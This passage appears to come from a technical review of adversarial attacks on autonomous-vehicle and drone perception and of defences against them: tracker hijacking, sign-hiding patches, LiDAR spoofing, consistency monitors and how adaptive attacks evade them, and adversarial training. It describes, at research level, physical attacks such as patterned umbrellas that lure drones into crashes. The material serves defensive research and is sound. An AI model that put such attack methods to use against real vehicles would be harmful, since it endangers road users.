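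The team tested the attack on 20 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public set of driving videos. In half, the attack was meant to make a parked car appear to move into the lane, and in the other half, to make a car ahead appear to move out of it. The attack had to corrupt the detections in two to three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with at most about 25 percent for an attack that only hid the car. A single frame was enough in 30 or 50 percent of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new detections.

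The parked-car version looks more dangerous. The false track could last for two seconds, and a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² for that long slows by 12 m/s. If the driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds late, the gap shrinks by 18 metres. In the other version, the car ahead goes untracked for only the 0.2 seconds needed to confirm a new track, unless the patch continues to hide it. If the two vehicles are closing at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 2 metres in that time, which matters only when it is already very short.

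These are estimates of what could happen, because the researchers altered recorded video and did not simulate a vehicle's response. They counted an attack as successful if the real car no longer matched any existing track after the attack stopped. They picked the 20 clips by hand from a random sample of 100, so the success rates may not apply to ordinary traffic.

Changing the thresholds doesn't remove the weakness. The team also tried an *R* of 5 frames and an *H* of 2, and hijacking still took two to three frames on average. A false track would then disappear after a sixth of a second, which is much safer, but an attacker could erase a tracked car by hiding it for only five frames. A filter that puts less trust in new detections would respond more slowly to a false box, but also to a real car that swerves.

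### Too many tracks to process

A tracker also has to finish before the next frame arrives. The number of comparisons it makes is roughly the number of tracks times the number of detections. An earlier attack called SlowTrack exploits this by making the detector report many objects that don't exist. These false detections start phantom tracks, and later ones renew the tracks before they expire.

Tracks can still build up when the number of detections per frame is limited. If the detector passes on at most *D* boxes per frame and unmatched tracks survive for *R* frames, roughly *RD* tracks can accumulate, and comparing them with the next *D* boxes takes *RD*² comparisons. Gu and colleagues set *D* to 500 and *R* to 30, which gives 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million comparisons.

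In their tests, on a small computer like those built into robots and vehicles, the attack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds per frame. The slowest 1 percent of frames took at least 191 milliseconds to process in full, compared with 41 without the attack. In 191 milliseconds, a car travelling at 25 metres a second covers almost 5 metres.

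Their defence, TrackShield, limits how many tracks can start in each frame when the tracker's workload looks abnormal. If the abnormal load persists, it also deletes tracks that are new or weakly matched. A third measure always caps the number of pairs of tracks and detections that the tracker compares, at 564 per frame in the main test. With all three in place, tracking time under attack fell to 6.3 milliseconds, and the share of frames that took longer than 50 milliseconds to process fell from 100 percent to 0.7 percent.

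The tracker was fast again, but it missed almost every pedestrian. Gu and colleagues measured accuracy on 400 frames of street video in which pedestrians appear 12,075 times. Under attack and without the defence, the tracker missed 8,263 of these appearances and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield at its default setting, false reports fell to 36, but misses rose to 12,047 because the defence deletes every new track while the alarm lasts, including those of real people. When the defence spared tracks in their first frame, the tracker still missed over 95 percent of the appearances.

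Gu and colleagues argue that prompt but degraded output still gives a fallback system a chance to respond, whereas a stalled tracker leaves the planner with an outdated scene. This is reasonable only if another part of the vehicle can distinguish a failing tracker from an empty road.

On ordinary video, the default setting raised misses only slightly, from 3,860 to 4,007. A more sensitive alarm raised them to 9,938, so a poor choice of threshold could do serious harm with no attacker present. The attacker had full knowledge of the undefended model and no limit on how visibly the images could be changed. An attacker who adapts to TrackShield can't exceed the cap on comparisons but can still overload steps that the cap doesn't cover. In a second tracker, which also compares objects' appearance, each attacked frame still took 10.9 seconds with the defence, down from 26.7, because the appearance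 step comes before the cap.

### How a change of class erased a pedestrian's history

The Uber test vehicle in Tempe had the opposite problem. Its tracker followed the woman until the crash, but the software that forecast her path discarded her earlier positions whenever the system reclassified her. The NTSB timeline shows how often this happened. The SUV was in the right lane, and "left lane" in the table means the lane next to it.

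| Seconds before impact | Class | Motion history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | First detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR) | None | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Discarded | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | In use | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Discarded at each switch | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
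| 2.6 | Bicycle | Discarded | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | In use | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Discarded | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Discarded | In the SUV's lane |

Her motion was simple enough for the constant-velocity filter described above. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact, and 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the left lane. Based on the lane widths in the NTSB report, she was moving at a little under 6 feet a second. At that pace she would be about 22 feet farther across after another 3.9 seconds. The SUV's lane began 13.6 feet away and was 13.6 feet wide, so even this rough forecast would have put her in front of the SUV.

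The switches also left the software with very short histories. It discarded her positions at 2.6 seconds and began again, so at 2.5 seconds it had only a tenth of a second of motion to use. Over such a short time, small errors in position produce large errors in speed, as in the example of the crossing pedestrian.

But keeping the history might not have been enough. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, her classification stayed the same and the software used her recent positions. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to a bicycle there. That goal apparently outweighed a full second of evidence that she was moving across the road.

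NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, describes Uber's own simulation of the crash with revised software that keeps an object's history when its class changes. Using the sensor data from the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The new software also included other changes, such as allowing for people who cross outside a crosswalk, so the result doesn't show how much the retained history contributed.

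### Signs that a car remembers until it passes them

A traffic sign stays in one place, so a car can safely remember it for much longer than a pedestrian. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found such a memory while testing whether published attacks work on commercial cars. They tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years but did not link the results to manufacturers.

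One car model recognized only STOP signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both. The researchers reproduced three attacks that use an adversarial patch or poster to hide a sign, and prepared each attack against two publicly available detectors. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, and they made three drives for each.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved hiding a STOP sign from the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent that the original papers reported for detectors the attacks had not been designed against. The overall rate understates the risk to owners of the vulnerable model, since the same printed sign could defeat every car that runs the same software.

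The failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. The cars also approached at only 5 mph, the speed limit of the car park where the team ran the tests. They took about 22 seconds to cover the roughly 50 metres to the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so they had far more chances to detect it than they would have on a road.

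To investigate the failures, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a normal sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds. When they drove past the spot, three of the four models still responded to the missing sign in every run. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an unseen object for at most 3 seconds. The researchers call the longer memory "spatial memorization" because the system stores the sign until the car passes its position, however long that takes. The memory is therefore only as accurate as the car's estimate of its own movement.

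Memory makes a sign harder to hide, because the car may store the sign if the attack lapses even once. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be a major reason why the attacks failed. Their results show that it can't be the only reason, because the fourth model showed no such memory and still resisted all six attacks on it. Two attacks also defeated a model that did have the memory. Some of the attacks probably failed because the cars' detectors differ from the public ones.

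### Hiding a sign and inventing one

The same memory that protects a real sign also preserves a false one. If one detection is enough for the car to store a sign, an attacker who wants to hide it has to succeed in every frame, while an attacker who wants a false sign to appear has to succeed only once. Let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the chance of hiding the sign in frame *i*, and *a<sub>i</sub>* the chance of making a false one appear. If the *n* frames are independent,

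*P*(hidden) = *h*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub>…*h<sub>n</sub>*

*P*(false sign stored) = 1 − (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *a<sub>n</sub>*)

Over 20 frames, an attack that hides a sign 90 percent of the time in each frame has a 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12 percent, chance of hiding it in all of them. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10 percent of the time in each frame has a 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88 percent, chance of making it appear at least once. Ranking these attacks by per-frame success rate would put them in the wrong order.

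Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to success rates they had measured outdoors with printed attacks. They divided the car's approach into periods of up to a second instead of treating each frame separately. For an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, the success rate of one hiding attack fell from an average of 57 percent per frame to 7 percent for the whole approach. They also compared two attacks from one earlier paper against detectors that the attacks had not been designed for. The hiding attack would succeed 12 percent of the time and the appearing attack 64 percent. The rates for a whole approach are calculated, and the team did not test false signs on the four commercial cars.

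Real frames are correlated. Successive frames show the same patch in the same light from almost the same angle, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. This helps an attacker who is trying to hide a sign and hinders one who is trying to make a false sign appear. If the 20 frames behave like four independent groups of five identical frames, the hiding attack succeeds 66 percent of the time and the false-sign attack 34 percent. If the attack has the same result in all 20 frames, the rates return to 90 and 10 percent.

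Success also varies with distance. The hiding attack with an average success rate of 57 percent worked in practically every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car with spatial memory would probably detect the sign at close range and store it, no matter how well the attack had worked farther away.

The rule for storing a sign matters just as much. If the car must detect a sign in three frames in a row before storing it, the result for 20 independent frames reverses, with the hiding attack succeeding about 98 percent of the time and the appearing attack about 2 percent. The tests on the commercial cars show that a sign clearly visible for one second is stored, but a camera may record 20 frames in that second, and the manufacturers have not said how many the car needs.

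## Temporal consistency checks as attack detectors

When a new detection doesn't fit an object's track, a tracker smooths over the mismatch and passes its best estimate to the planner. A monitor instead uses the mismatch to warn that perception may be wrong, perhaps because someone is deceiving the vehicle.

In the earlier hijacking example, a tracker accepts a false box 0.9 metres to one side of a car. A monitor could calculate that moving 0.9 metres in a thirtieth of a second requires a sideways speed of 27 metres a second, which no car can reach. If the detector's usual error is 10 centimetres per frame, the gap between two successive boxes has a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres. The jump is more than six times that, so ordinary error would almost never cause it.

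An attacker who knows about the monitor could move the box by 3 centimetres per frame. That is 0.9 metres a second, a normal speed for a lane change, and after four seconds the track is a lane's width away from the real car. The monitor doesn't prevent this attack, but the attacker has to fool the detector in 120 frames instead of two or three.

Some monitors are based on the assumption that a real object has a history, others that it moves as its class normally does, and others that it doesn't vanish between frames.

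### A car with no history

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a monitor for phantom objects created by LiDAR spoofing. It runs an ordinary detector, which finds objects in the current point cloud, alongside a model called MotionNet. MotionNet uses only the previous 20 scans to predict the current scene as a grid seen from above, with a label such as "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "background" in each cell.

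The software then flattens the detector's 3D boxes onto the same grid and counts the predicted labels inside each box. If the most common label doesn't match the detector's class, the software flags the object. For example, if a car's box covers 100 cells and MotionNet labels 80 of them "vehicle", which is about the average for real cars in the tests, the car passes. A phantom that appears only in the current scan stands where earlier scans showed empty road, so MotionNet labels most of its cells "background" and the software flags it.

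You et al. tested the method on ten short drives from nuScenes. They inserted one false object about 8 metres ahead of the vehicle in each of 362 frames, and repeated this for three types of object and two detectors.

| False object | Detector | Frames in which the detector reported it | Share of those that 3D-TC2 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | PointPillars | 353 | 98.6% |
| Car | SECOND | 349 | 98.3% |
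| Pedestrian | PointPillars | 325 | 56.9% |
| Pedestrian | SECOND | 158 | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | PointPillars | 341 | 95.0% |
| Cyclist | SECOND | 343 | 45.8% |

The result for cars is slightly better than the 94 to 94.5 percent that You and colleagues cite for two single-scan defences. They also report 91 percent recall for cars, and describe recall as a measure of how well the method recognizes both spoofed and genuine objects. If this means that 91 percent of real cars pass, about one real car in 11 would set off an alarm.

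The results for people are much weaker. You et al. attribute this to MotionNet's poor classification of pedestrians and especially cyclists. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a model that misses pedestrians should make the monitor reject real ones, not accept a false one on an empty road. The 95 percent figure for cyclists is also less impressive than it looks, because the monitor would probably flag most real cyclists too. In frames without an attack, MotionNet gave the cyclist label to only about 1 percent of the cells inside nearby cyclists' boxes.

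With the faster detector, the monitor processes about 41 frames a second, which is fast enough for driving. With SECOND, it processes about 18. Both figures are calculated partly from published running times for the models.

A bigger limitation is that each phantom lasted for only one frame. The nuScenes LiDAR records about 20 scans a second, so a tracker that waits 0.2 seconds before confirming a track would have filtered the phantom out anyway. If a phantom lasts for one second, every scan that MotionNet receives contains it, and the prediction probably will too. The monitor has to detect the phantom before then, and the vehicle has to keep a record of the alarm afterwards. You et al. left attacks over continuous frames to future work.

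### False objects that are there from the start

The test also placed each phantom where a real car could hardly appear without warning. Farther away, real objects often appear with no earlier detections, as when a car comes around a bend. This can also happen at close range. The child in Santa Monica stepped out from behind a parked SUV, and a monitor that treats new objects as suspect could have flagged the child as a false detection.

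An attacker can exploit this by making a phantom first appear at a distance and then come closer at the rate a parked car would. The phantom then has a normal history by the time the vehicle has to brake for it.

The same problem affects hidden objects. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to detect an attack that makes a visible object disappear abruptly, but not one that hides an object throughout the vehicle's approach. The altered cone that Cao et al. tested in simulation is an example of the second kind, because a monitor would have had no earlier detection to use for comparison.

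### A person who moves like a car

In *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), Man, Muller and colleagues proposed PercepGuard, a monitor for attacks that change how an object is classified. For example, an attacker might mount a screen on the back of a car so that the vehicle behind classifies the car as a person and stops on a highway.

PercepGuard takes the sequence of bounding boxes in an object's track, each described by its centre, height and width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, predicts the object's class from the boxes alone. A pedestrian's box, for example, is usually tall, narrow and near the edge of the image, while a car's box is wider and often moves faster. If the predicted class differs from the one the detector assigned, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It does not examine the pixels, so it can work whether the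 attacker used a patch, a projector or a light shone into the camera.

On recorded driving video, PercepGuard detected up to 99 percent of patch attacks, with false alarms on at most 5 percent of normal tracks. Adaptive attackers lowered the detection rate to 85.6 percent by also changing the shape of the bounding box, making a car's box tall and narrow like a person's.

Man and colleagues responded by giving the network the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres a second, 30 metres behind a car moving at the same speed, and a patch makes the detector classify the car as a person. A person standing there would be 15 metres away a second later, and their bounding box would be twice as tall. Because the car's box stays the same size, the supposed person would have to be running at 15 metres a second (34 mph). With the speed data,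 detection of adaptive attacks rose to 99 percent in simulation.

In real-world tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), by another team, reports a weaker result for PercepGuard. On 147 attack sequences that made a detector classify cars as pedestrians, PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.781. For comparison, 99 percent detection with 5 percent false alarms would give an F1 score of 0.97 on equal numbers of attacked and normal tracks. The comparison is rough because F1 depends on that mix. The researchers were also promoting a rival defence, which scored 0.812 to 0.834.

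### Checking for wheels and limbs

PercepGuard can't detect an attack that gives a car a false but plausible motion. If someone hijacks a car's track so that the car appears to change lanes, the motion still looks like a car's. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by looking for an object's parts, such as a car's wheels and roof or a person's head and limbs.

The software matches each set of parts to a tracked object. After a hijacking, the false track has no parts inside it, and the parts of the real car have no track around them. Either mismatch raises an alarm. A second network tests whether the parts move consistently over time, so an attacker would also have to deceive the part detector for many frames.

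VOGUES detected 99.5 percent of digital attacks and 93.9 percent of physical ones when the attacker didn't know about the defense. Its false alarm rate on normal driving data was 1.8 percent. It can't detect a fake object created by an attacker, because a realistic picture of a pedestrian has a realistic head and limbs.

It is unclear how much harder VOGUES makes an adaptive attack. According to the abstract, attackers need alterations 30 times as strong as in earlier work on tracking attacks. According to the introduction, the alterations must be 49.9 percent stronger than in a non-adaptive attack. The baselines differ, but the two figures give very different impressions of the protection.

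*PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, also looks for misclassified objects by combining several kinds of reasoning about each object.

### Detections that suddenly disappear

Some adversarial patches make a detector miss most or all of the objects in view. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) describes ADAV, which compares the detector's output for each frame with its output from half a second earlier. A large difference suggests that a patch has come into view.

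The difference measure averaged 25.5 between two ordinary frames, with a standard deviation of 6.2. When a patch appeared between them, it averaged 46.9, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If both sets of values are normally distributed, a threshold of 36 would flag about 99 percent of patched frames, but also 4.5 percent of ordinary ones, which is more than one false alarm a second at 30 frames a second.

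After an alarm, ADAV finds the pixels that contributed most to the difference, covers them with a neutral colour and runs the detector again. If no region stands out, it leaves the image unchanged. Mu therefore argues that false alarms do little harm. On ordinary video, ADAV lowered the detector's mAP only from 0.46 to 0.44. On attacked video, it raised mAP from 0.22 to 0.36, recovering a little over half the loss. Processing slowed from 63 frames a second to 56 on ordinary video and 20 under attack.

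ADAV flagged 95 percent of frames with large patches but only 52 percent of those with small ones. Mu considers small patches less important because they do less damage. But a patch on a real sign looks small from a distance and larger as the car approaches, so it would first appear at the size ADAV detects least reliably.

This matters because ADAV uses its own earlier outputs as the reference. It assumes the first half-second of video is clean, then stores the output of every frame it accepts or repairs. If it misses a patch, the corrupted output becomes the reference for a frame half a second later, and two similarly corrupted frames may agree. Mu's test partly covers this problem because the patches grew and shrank smoothly, but they were added digitally to recorded video and moved along random paths. A patch designed to suppress detections gradually might evade ADAV more often.

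Other monitors compare several cameras as well as successive frames, as *AD²* (2026) proposes.

### Adaptive attacks on a drone that follows people

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested PercepGuard and VOGUES against an attack designed to evade them. The targets were drones that follow a person by camera and keep their distance by keeping the person's bounding box the same size. The attacker holds an umbrella with an adversarial pattern, which makes the tracker's box shrink to a small part of the umbrella. The drone responds as if the person had moved away and flies closer.

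The adaptive version also keeps the box at a person's proportions and shrinks it gradually, and against VOGUES it imitates a human pose. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm, averaged over four tracking models.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | No figure | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the monitor | 60.7% | 88.8% |
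| Adaptive attack | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The adaptive attack almost completely evaded PercepGuard. It still set off VOGUES about half the time, but an ordinary umbrella did so more often, so a drone operator couldn't tell from an alarm whether someone was attacking the drone or just using an umbrella. The alarm would still be useful if the operator were willing to stop following anyone who opened an umbrella.

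Evading the monitors did little to reduce the attack's success. Against the tracker most vulnerable to the original attack, the average success rate fell from 78.7 percent to 76.8 percent with the PercepGuard constraint and to 69.4 percent with the VOGUES constraint. The success rate rose against one other tracker.

These results don't show that PercepGuard would fail as badly in a car. Xie and colleagues gave it only the last ten boxes, without the speed data that Man and colleagues had added to resist adaptive attacks. The attack also leaves the person's class unchanged, while PercepGuard checks for changes of class. For VOGUES, the team had to adapt multi-object tracking software and retrain one of its networks, because the original wasn't public. The attacker had full knowledge of the models, and the evasion tests used recorded video with the umbrella's pattern added digitally.

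Flight tests still showed the underlying weakness in three commercial drones, each flown ten times. A printed umbrella drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro to within 9 metres six times, close enough to capture it with a net gun, and caused a DJI Neo to crash six times and a HoverAir eight times. The umbrella in these flights was not designed to evade a monitor.

Xie and colleagues also tested VisionGuard, a 2024 defence that checks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's own motion. The attack did not trigger it at any threshold they tried, even at thresholds where normal following did. This evidence is thin because the test used one attack and one normal flight of about 13 seconds each, both in a simulator.

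A separate defence with the same name inspects images of traffic signs. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* extends it by taking a majority vote over successive frames. If a detector is right about 80 percent of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 frames is right almost 99 percent of the time. Successive frames are correlated, so the real gain is probably smaller. The FlyTrap tests did not include this defence.

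*Spatiotemporal Consistency* (Muller, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later article by several of the PercepGuard and VOGUES researchers, calls the approach "A Universal Defense" in its subtitle. The results with adaptive attacks don't support a claim that broad.

### A parked car that seems about to pull out

Some attacks evade a monitor by changing something it doesn't check. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, placed pieces of cardboard near a parked car. The extra laser points slightly changed the car's bounding box and made its estimated heading swing from frame to frame. The path-prediction software then forecast that the parked car would drive into the victim's lane.

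PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes (1 percent), less than the 5 percent of normal tracks it can flag by mistake. It missed the rest because the object really is a car, the detector labels it as a car, and its box stays within about a metre of the right place.

Lou and colleagues then designed a monitor for the property that their attack disturbs. A car can only turn as sharply as its steering allows, so its heading can change between two frames by at most

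Δ*h*<sub>max</sub> = *v*Δ*t* tan(*θ*<sub>max</sub>)/*L*

where *v* is the car's speed, Δ*t* is the time between frames, *θ*<sub>max</sub> is the largest steering angle and *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles. With the values they chose (1 radian and 2.5 metres), a car moving at 5 metres a second can turn by about 18 degrees in a tenth of a second. A box that reverses direction between frames is clearly impossible.

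The monitor flags a scene if at least two frames exceed the limit. It caught 178 of the 400 attacks, or 44.5 percent. When the software also replaced the impossible states with plausible ones, the share of scenes in which the parked car's predicted path crossed the victim's planned path fell from 40 to 25 percent. The formula is poorly suited to parked cars, because at zero speed the limit is zero and any jitter in the measured heading exceeds it.

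The attack also worked outside the dataset. The team drove a test car past a parked Tesla 20 times at 5 or 10 km/h, with the cardboard in the planned positions. In 18 of the drives, the recorded data shifted the driving software's planned path by more than a metre on average.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that produces smoother false motion. A fixed camouflage pattern looks different from different angles, so the detector's bounding box shifts steadily as the vehicle drives past, and the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. The researchers conclude that consistency checks can reduce this weakness but not remove it, though the study covered only a limited set of models and driving systems.

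### Why most alarms would be false

Even a monitor that works as advertised would mostly raise false alarms, because attacks are presumably rare. If a monitor detects a share *d* of attacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of normal tracks, and a share *q* of all tracks are under attack, the chance that an alarm is real is

*dq* / (*dq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

If one track in a million is under attack, PercepGuard's rates of 99 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms mean that an alarm has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a real attack (0.00000099/0.05000094). A car that tracks 1,000 objects an hour would raise about 50 false alarms an hour and encounter one attack every 1,000 hours on average.

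The attack rate of one in a million is only an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If attacks were 1,000 times as common, about 1 alarm in 50 would be real. Raising the detection rate would hardly help, since it is already 99 percent. For half the alarms to be real at the original attack rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about one in a million.

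Waiting for repeated alarms helps if the errors are independent. Four false alarms in a row would then occur on about 6 tracks in a million, and about 13 percent of all four-alarm runs would be real attacks. But a person on an electric scooter may trigger false alarms in PercepGuard in every frame, because she looks like a pedestrian and moves like a vehicle. False alarms are therefore likely to concentrate on unusual road users, like the woman in Tempe who was pushing a bicycle.

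### How rain affects the monitors

Rain makes false alarms more likely because it weakens or scatters laser pulses, so a real object may be missing from some scans. Suppose a monitor accepts an object only if the detector found it in all five previous scans. If rain lowers the detection rate from 99 to 80 percent per scan, the share of real objects that the monitor wrongly flags rises from 5 to 67 percent, assuming the scans are independent. A looser rule that requires three of the five scans would flag only about 6 percent of real objects in the rain, but a phantom would need to appear in just three scans to pass.

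Capraru, Lupu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* that attackers need significantly fewer false points to spoof a false object or hide a real one in rain, and that LiDAR defences, including temporal ones, have important limits in those conditions. The 3D-TC2 test results do not include separate figures for rain.

### What the vehicle should do after an alarm

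Attacks are so rare that, at the rates above, a flagged object is real 99.998 percent of the time. This largely rules out the most obvious response to a suspected phantom, which is to ignore it. You et al. therefore advise that when the monitor may be wrong, the vehicle should put safety first and avoid a collision.

A milder response is to prepare for both possibilities. If a PercepGuard alarm makes it unclear whether an object is a person or a car, the planner can leave enough room for either. If a tracked pedestrian suddenly vanishes, the vehicle can slow down and keep her track for longer than usual. Responding this way to a single false alarm causes little disruption, but a car that slows down 50 times an hour would annoy its passengers and the drivers behind.

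Repairing the data is riskier. ADAV covers suspicious pixels, and Lou and colleagues' method replaces impossible headings. Both reduced the damage in tests, but if the monitor is wrong, covering pixels could hide a real object and replacing a heading could erase a real swerve.

Alarms can also be useful after the drive. You et al. suggest using 3D-TC2 to analyse recorded data after an incident. A company with many vehicles could also compare alarms by location. If one place in a million has an attack, and five cars in a row raise an alarm at the same spot, the chance of a real attack is about 75 percent, provided the cars' false alarms are independent. They may not be, because a life-size picture of a person on a bus shelter could trigger a false alarm in every passing car, so someone would still have to look at the images.

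The closest thing to a manufacturer's own monitor in these studies is a drone mechanism that verifies the tracking state, for which Xie and colleagues cite DJI's developer documentation. They suspect that the DJI Neo and HoverAir crashed because they lack it. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed in their tests, although the umbrella still drew it closer. VOGUES has a co-author at the chipmaker Qualcomm, which suggests some industry interest but doesn't show that any product uses it.

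The tests of 3D-TC2, PercepGuard, VOGUES and ADAV used research software, so they don't show whether any production car has a similar monitor. A manufacturer might choose not to disclose one because the details would help adaptive attackers.

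## Adversarial training on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training changes the detector itself, whereas a monitor only checks it for signs of error. During training, software searches for the change to each input that causes the largest error, and the detector learns to give the right answer despite that change. The method comes from image classification. A model simple enough to work out by hand shows why changes too small to notice can matter.

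### How small changes add up

Suppose a model decides whether an image of 10,000 pixels contains a pedestrian. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and subtracts a constant. A positive score means yes. An attacker may shift each pixel by 2/255, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens the rest. The score falls by

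10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.78

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because most of its effects cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down at random, the score typically changes by √10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.008, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail when someone chooses the direction of each change.

An attack that changes the score by 0.78 changes the model's decision only if the original score is close enough to the decision threshold. Suppose the presence of a pedestrian shifts each pixel by an average of 1/255 in the direction that raises the score, and an empty road shifts each pixel equally in the opposite direction. The average scores are then 0.39 and −0.39. If each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 10/255, the score has a standard deviation of only about 0.04, so the model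 almost never makes a mistake on ordinary images. The attack still lowers the average pedestrian score from 0.39 to −0.39, which is the average score for an empty road.

Changing the weights on these pixels would not help, because the attack shifts each pixel twice as far as the pedestrian's presence does. To resist the attack, a model has to ignore the faint cues in these pixels and rely on stronger ones. The faint cues are useful on unaltered inputs, so ignoring them is one reason adversarial training can lower accuracy on those inputs, known as clean accuracy.

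### The min-max objective

Adversarial training sets two problems, one inside the other:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E[ max<sub>*δ* ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the correct answer, and *f* is the model with parameters *θ*. The loss *L* grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer, and E is the average over the training data. *S* is the set of alterations the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by up to 2/255. The inner search finds the alteration *δ* in *S* that raises the loss most. The outer update changes *θ* to lower the loss on that altered input.

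In the linear model, the weights give the answer to the inner search directly. A neural network has no such formula, so training usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts with a small or random alteration and repeats the step

*δ*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = Π<sub>*S*</sub>(*δ<sub>k</sub>* + *α* sign(∇<sub>*δ*</sub>*L*))

The gradient ∇<sub>*δ*</sub>*L* shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and each step moves every pixel by *α* in the direction that raises it. The projection Π<sub>*S*</sub> then brings the alteration back within the limits. For example, with a limit of 2/255 and a step of 1/255, the projection reduces a change of 3/255 to 2/255. After a fixed number of steps, training updates the model once and begins a new search on the next batch.

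Each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training update, so adding five steps to each update should take about six times as much computing. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) found that five-step PGD made training a camera detector take five times as long. The detector uses four frames, half a second apart, to find objects in the last one.

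PGD may also miss the worst alteration, and a poor search can make the training useless. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried a method that uses less computation, taking a single step from a random start. When they attacked the resulting detector with new noise, its mAP was 0.24 percent, compared with 0.74 percent for a detector without adversarial training. They attribute this to catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the alterations that one step produces but remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

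### What changes for driving

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, a detector is trained on a loss that combines errors in class, box position and whether an object is present. An alteration that raises the total loss therefore may not hide anyone from the detector. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues searched for noise that maximized the loss, they mostly got phantom objects. To hide real objects, they had to search for noise that brought the output closer to what the detector would produce for an empty scene. A detector trained against noise from only one of these searches might remain vulnerable to noise from the other.

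The difference in losses also ruled out "free" adversarial training, a popular way to save time. It uses the same gradient calculation to update both the model and the attack, so it works only if both use the same loss.

Patches need a different set *S* because a patch can change pixels completely, but only in a small area. In the linear example, a patch on 1 percent of the image covers 100 pixels. If it moves each one from one end of the brightness range to the other, the score changes by 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1.0, more than the 0.78 from slightly changing all 10,000 pixels. Training against only faint noise or only patches therefore doesn't cover the other attack.

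A solid object is harder still, because its shape determines both the camera's pixels and the LiDAR's points, so the search can't alter them separately and still describe something that could exist. Tu, Li and colleagues simulated an object on the roof of a car in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021). For each version of the object, their software calculated where the laser beams would hit it, drew it into the camera image under simulated sunlight, and removed points and pixels that would be out of view. Gradients could then flow back from the detector's output to the object's shape and colours.

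Optimizing an adversarial object from scratch for every update of the detector would have taken too much computation, so Tu and colleagues kept one object throughout training and improved it five times per update.

### Fresh examples and a fixed set

Adversarial training keeps making new attack examples against the current model as it trains. In a simpler method that is easily confused with it, researchers make the examples once, against the original model, and add them to the training data. Those examples may stop being the most harmful ones as the model changes.

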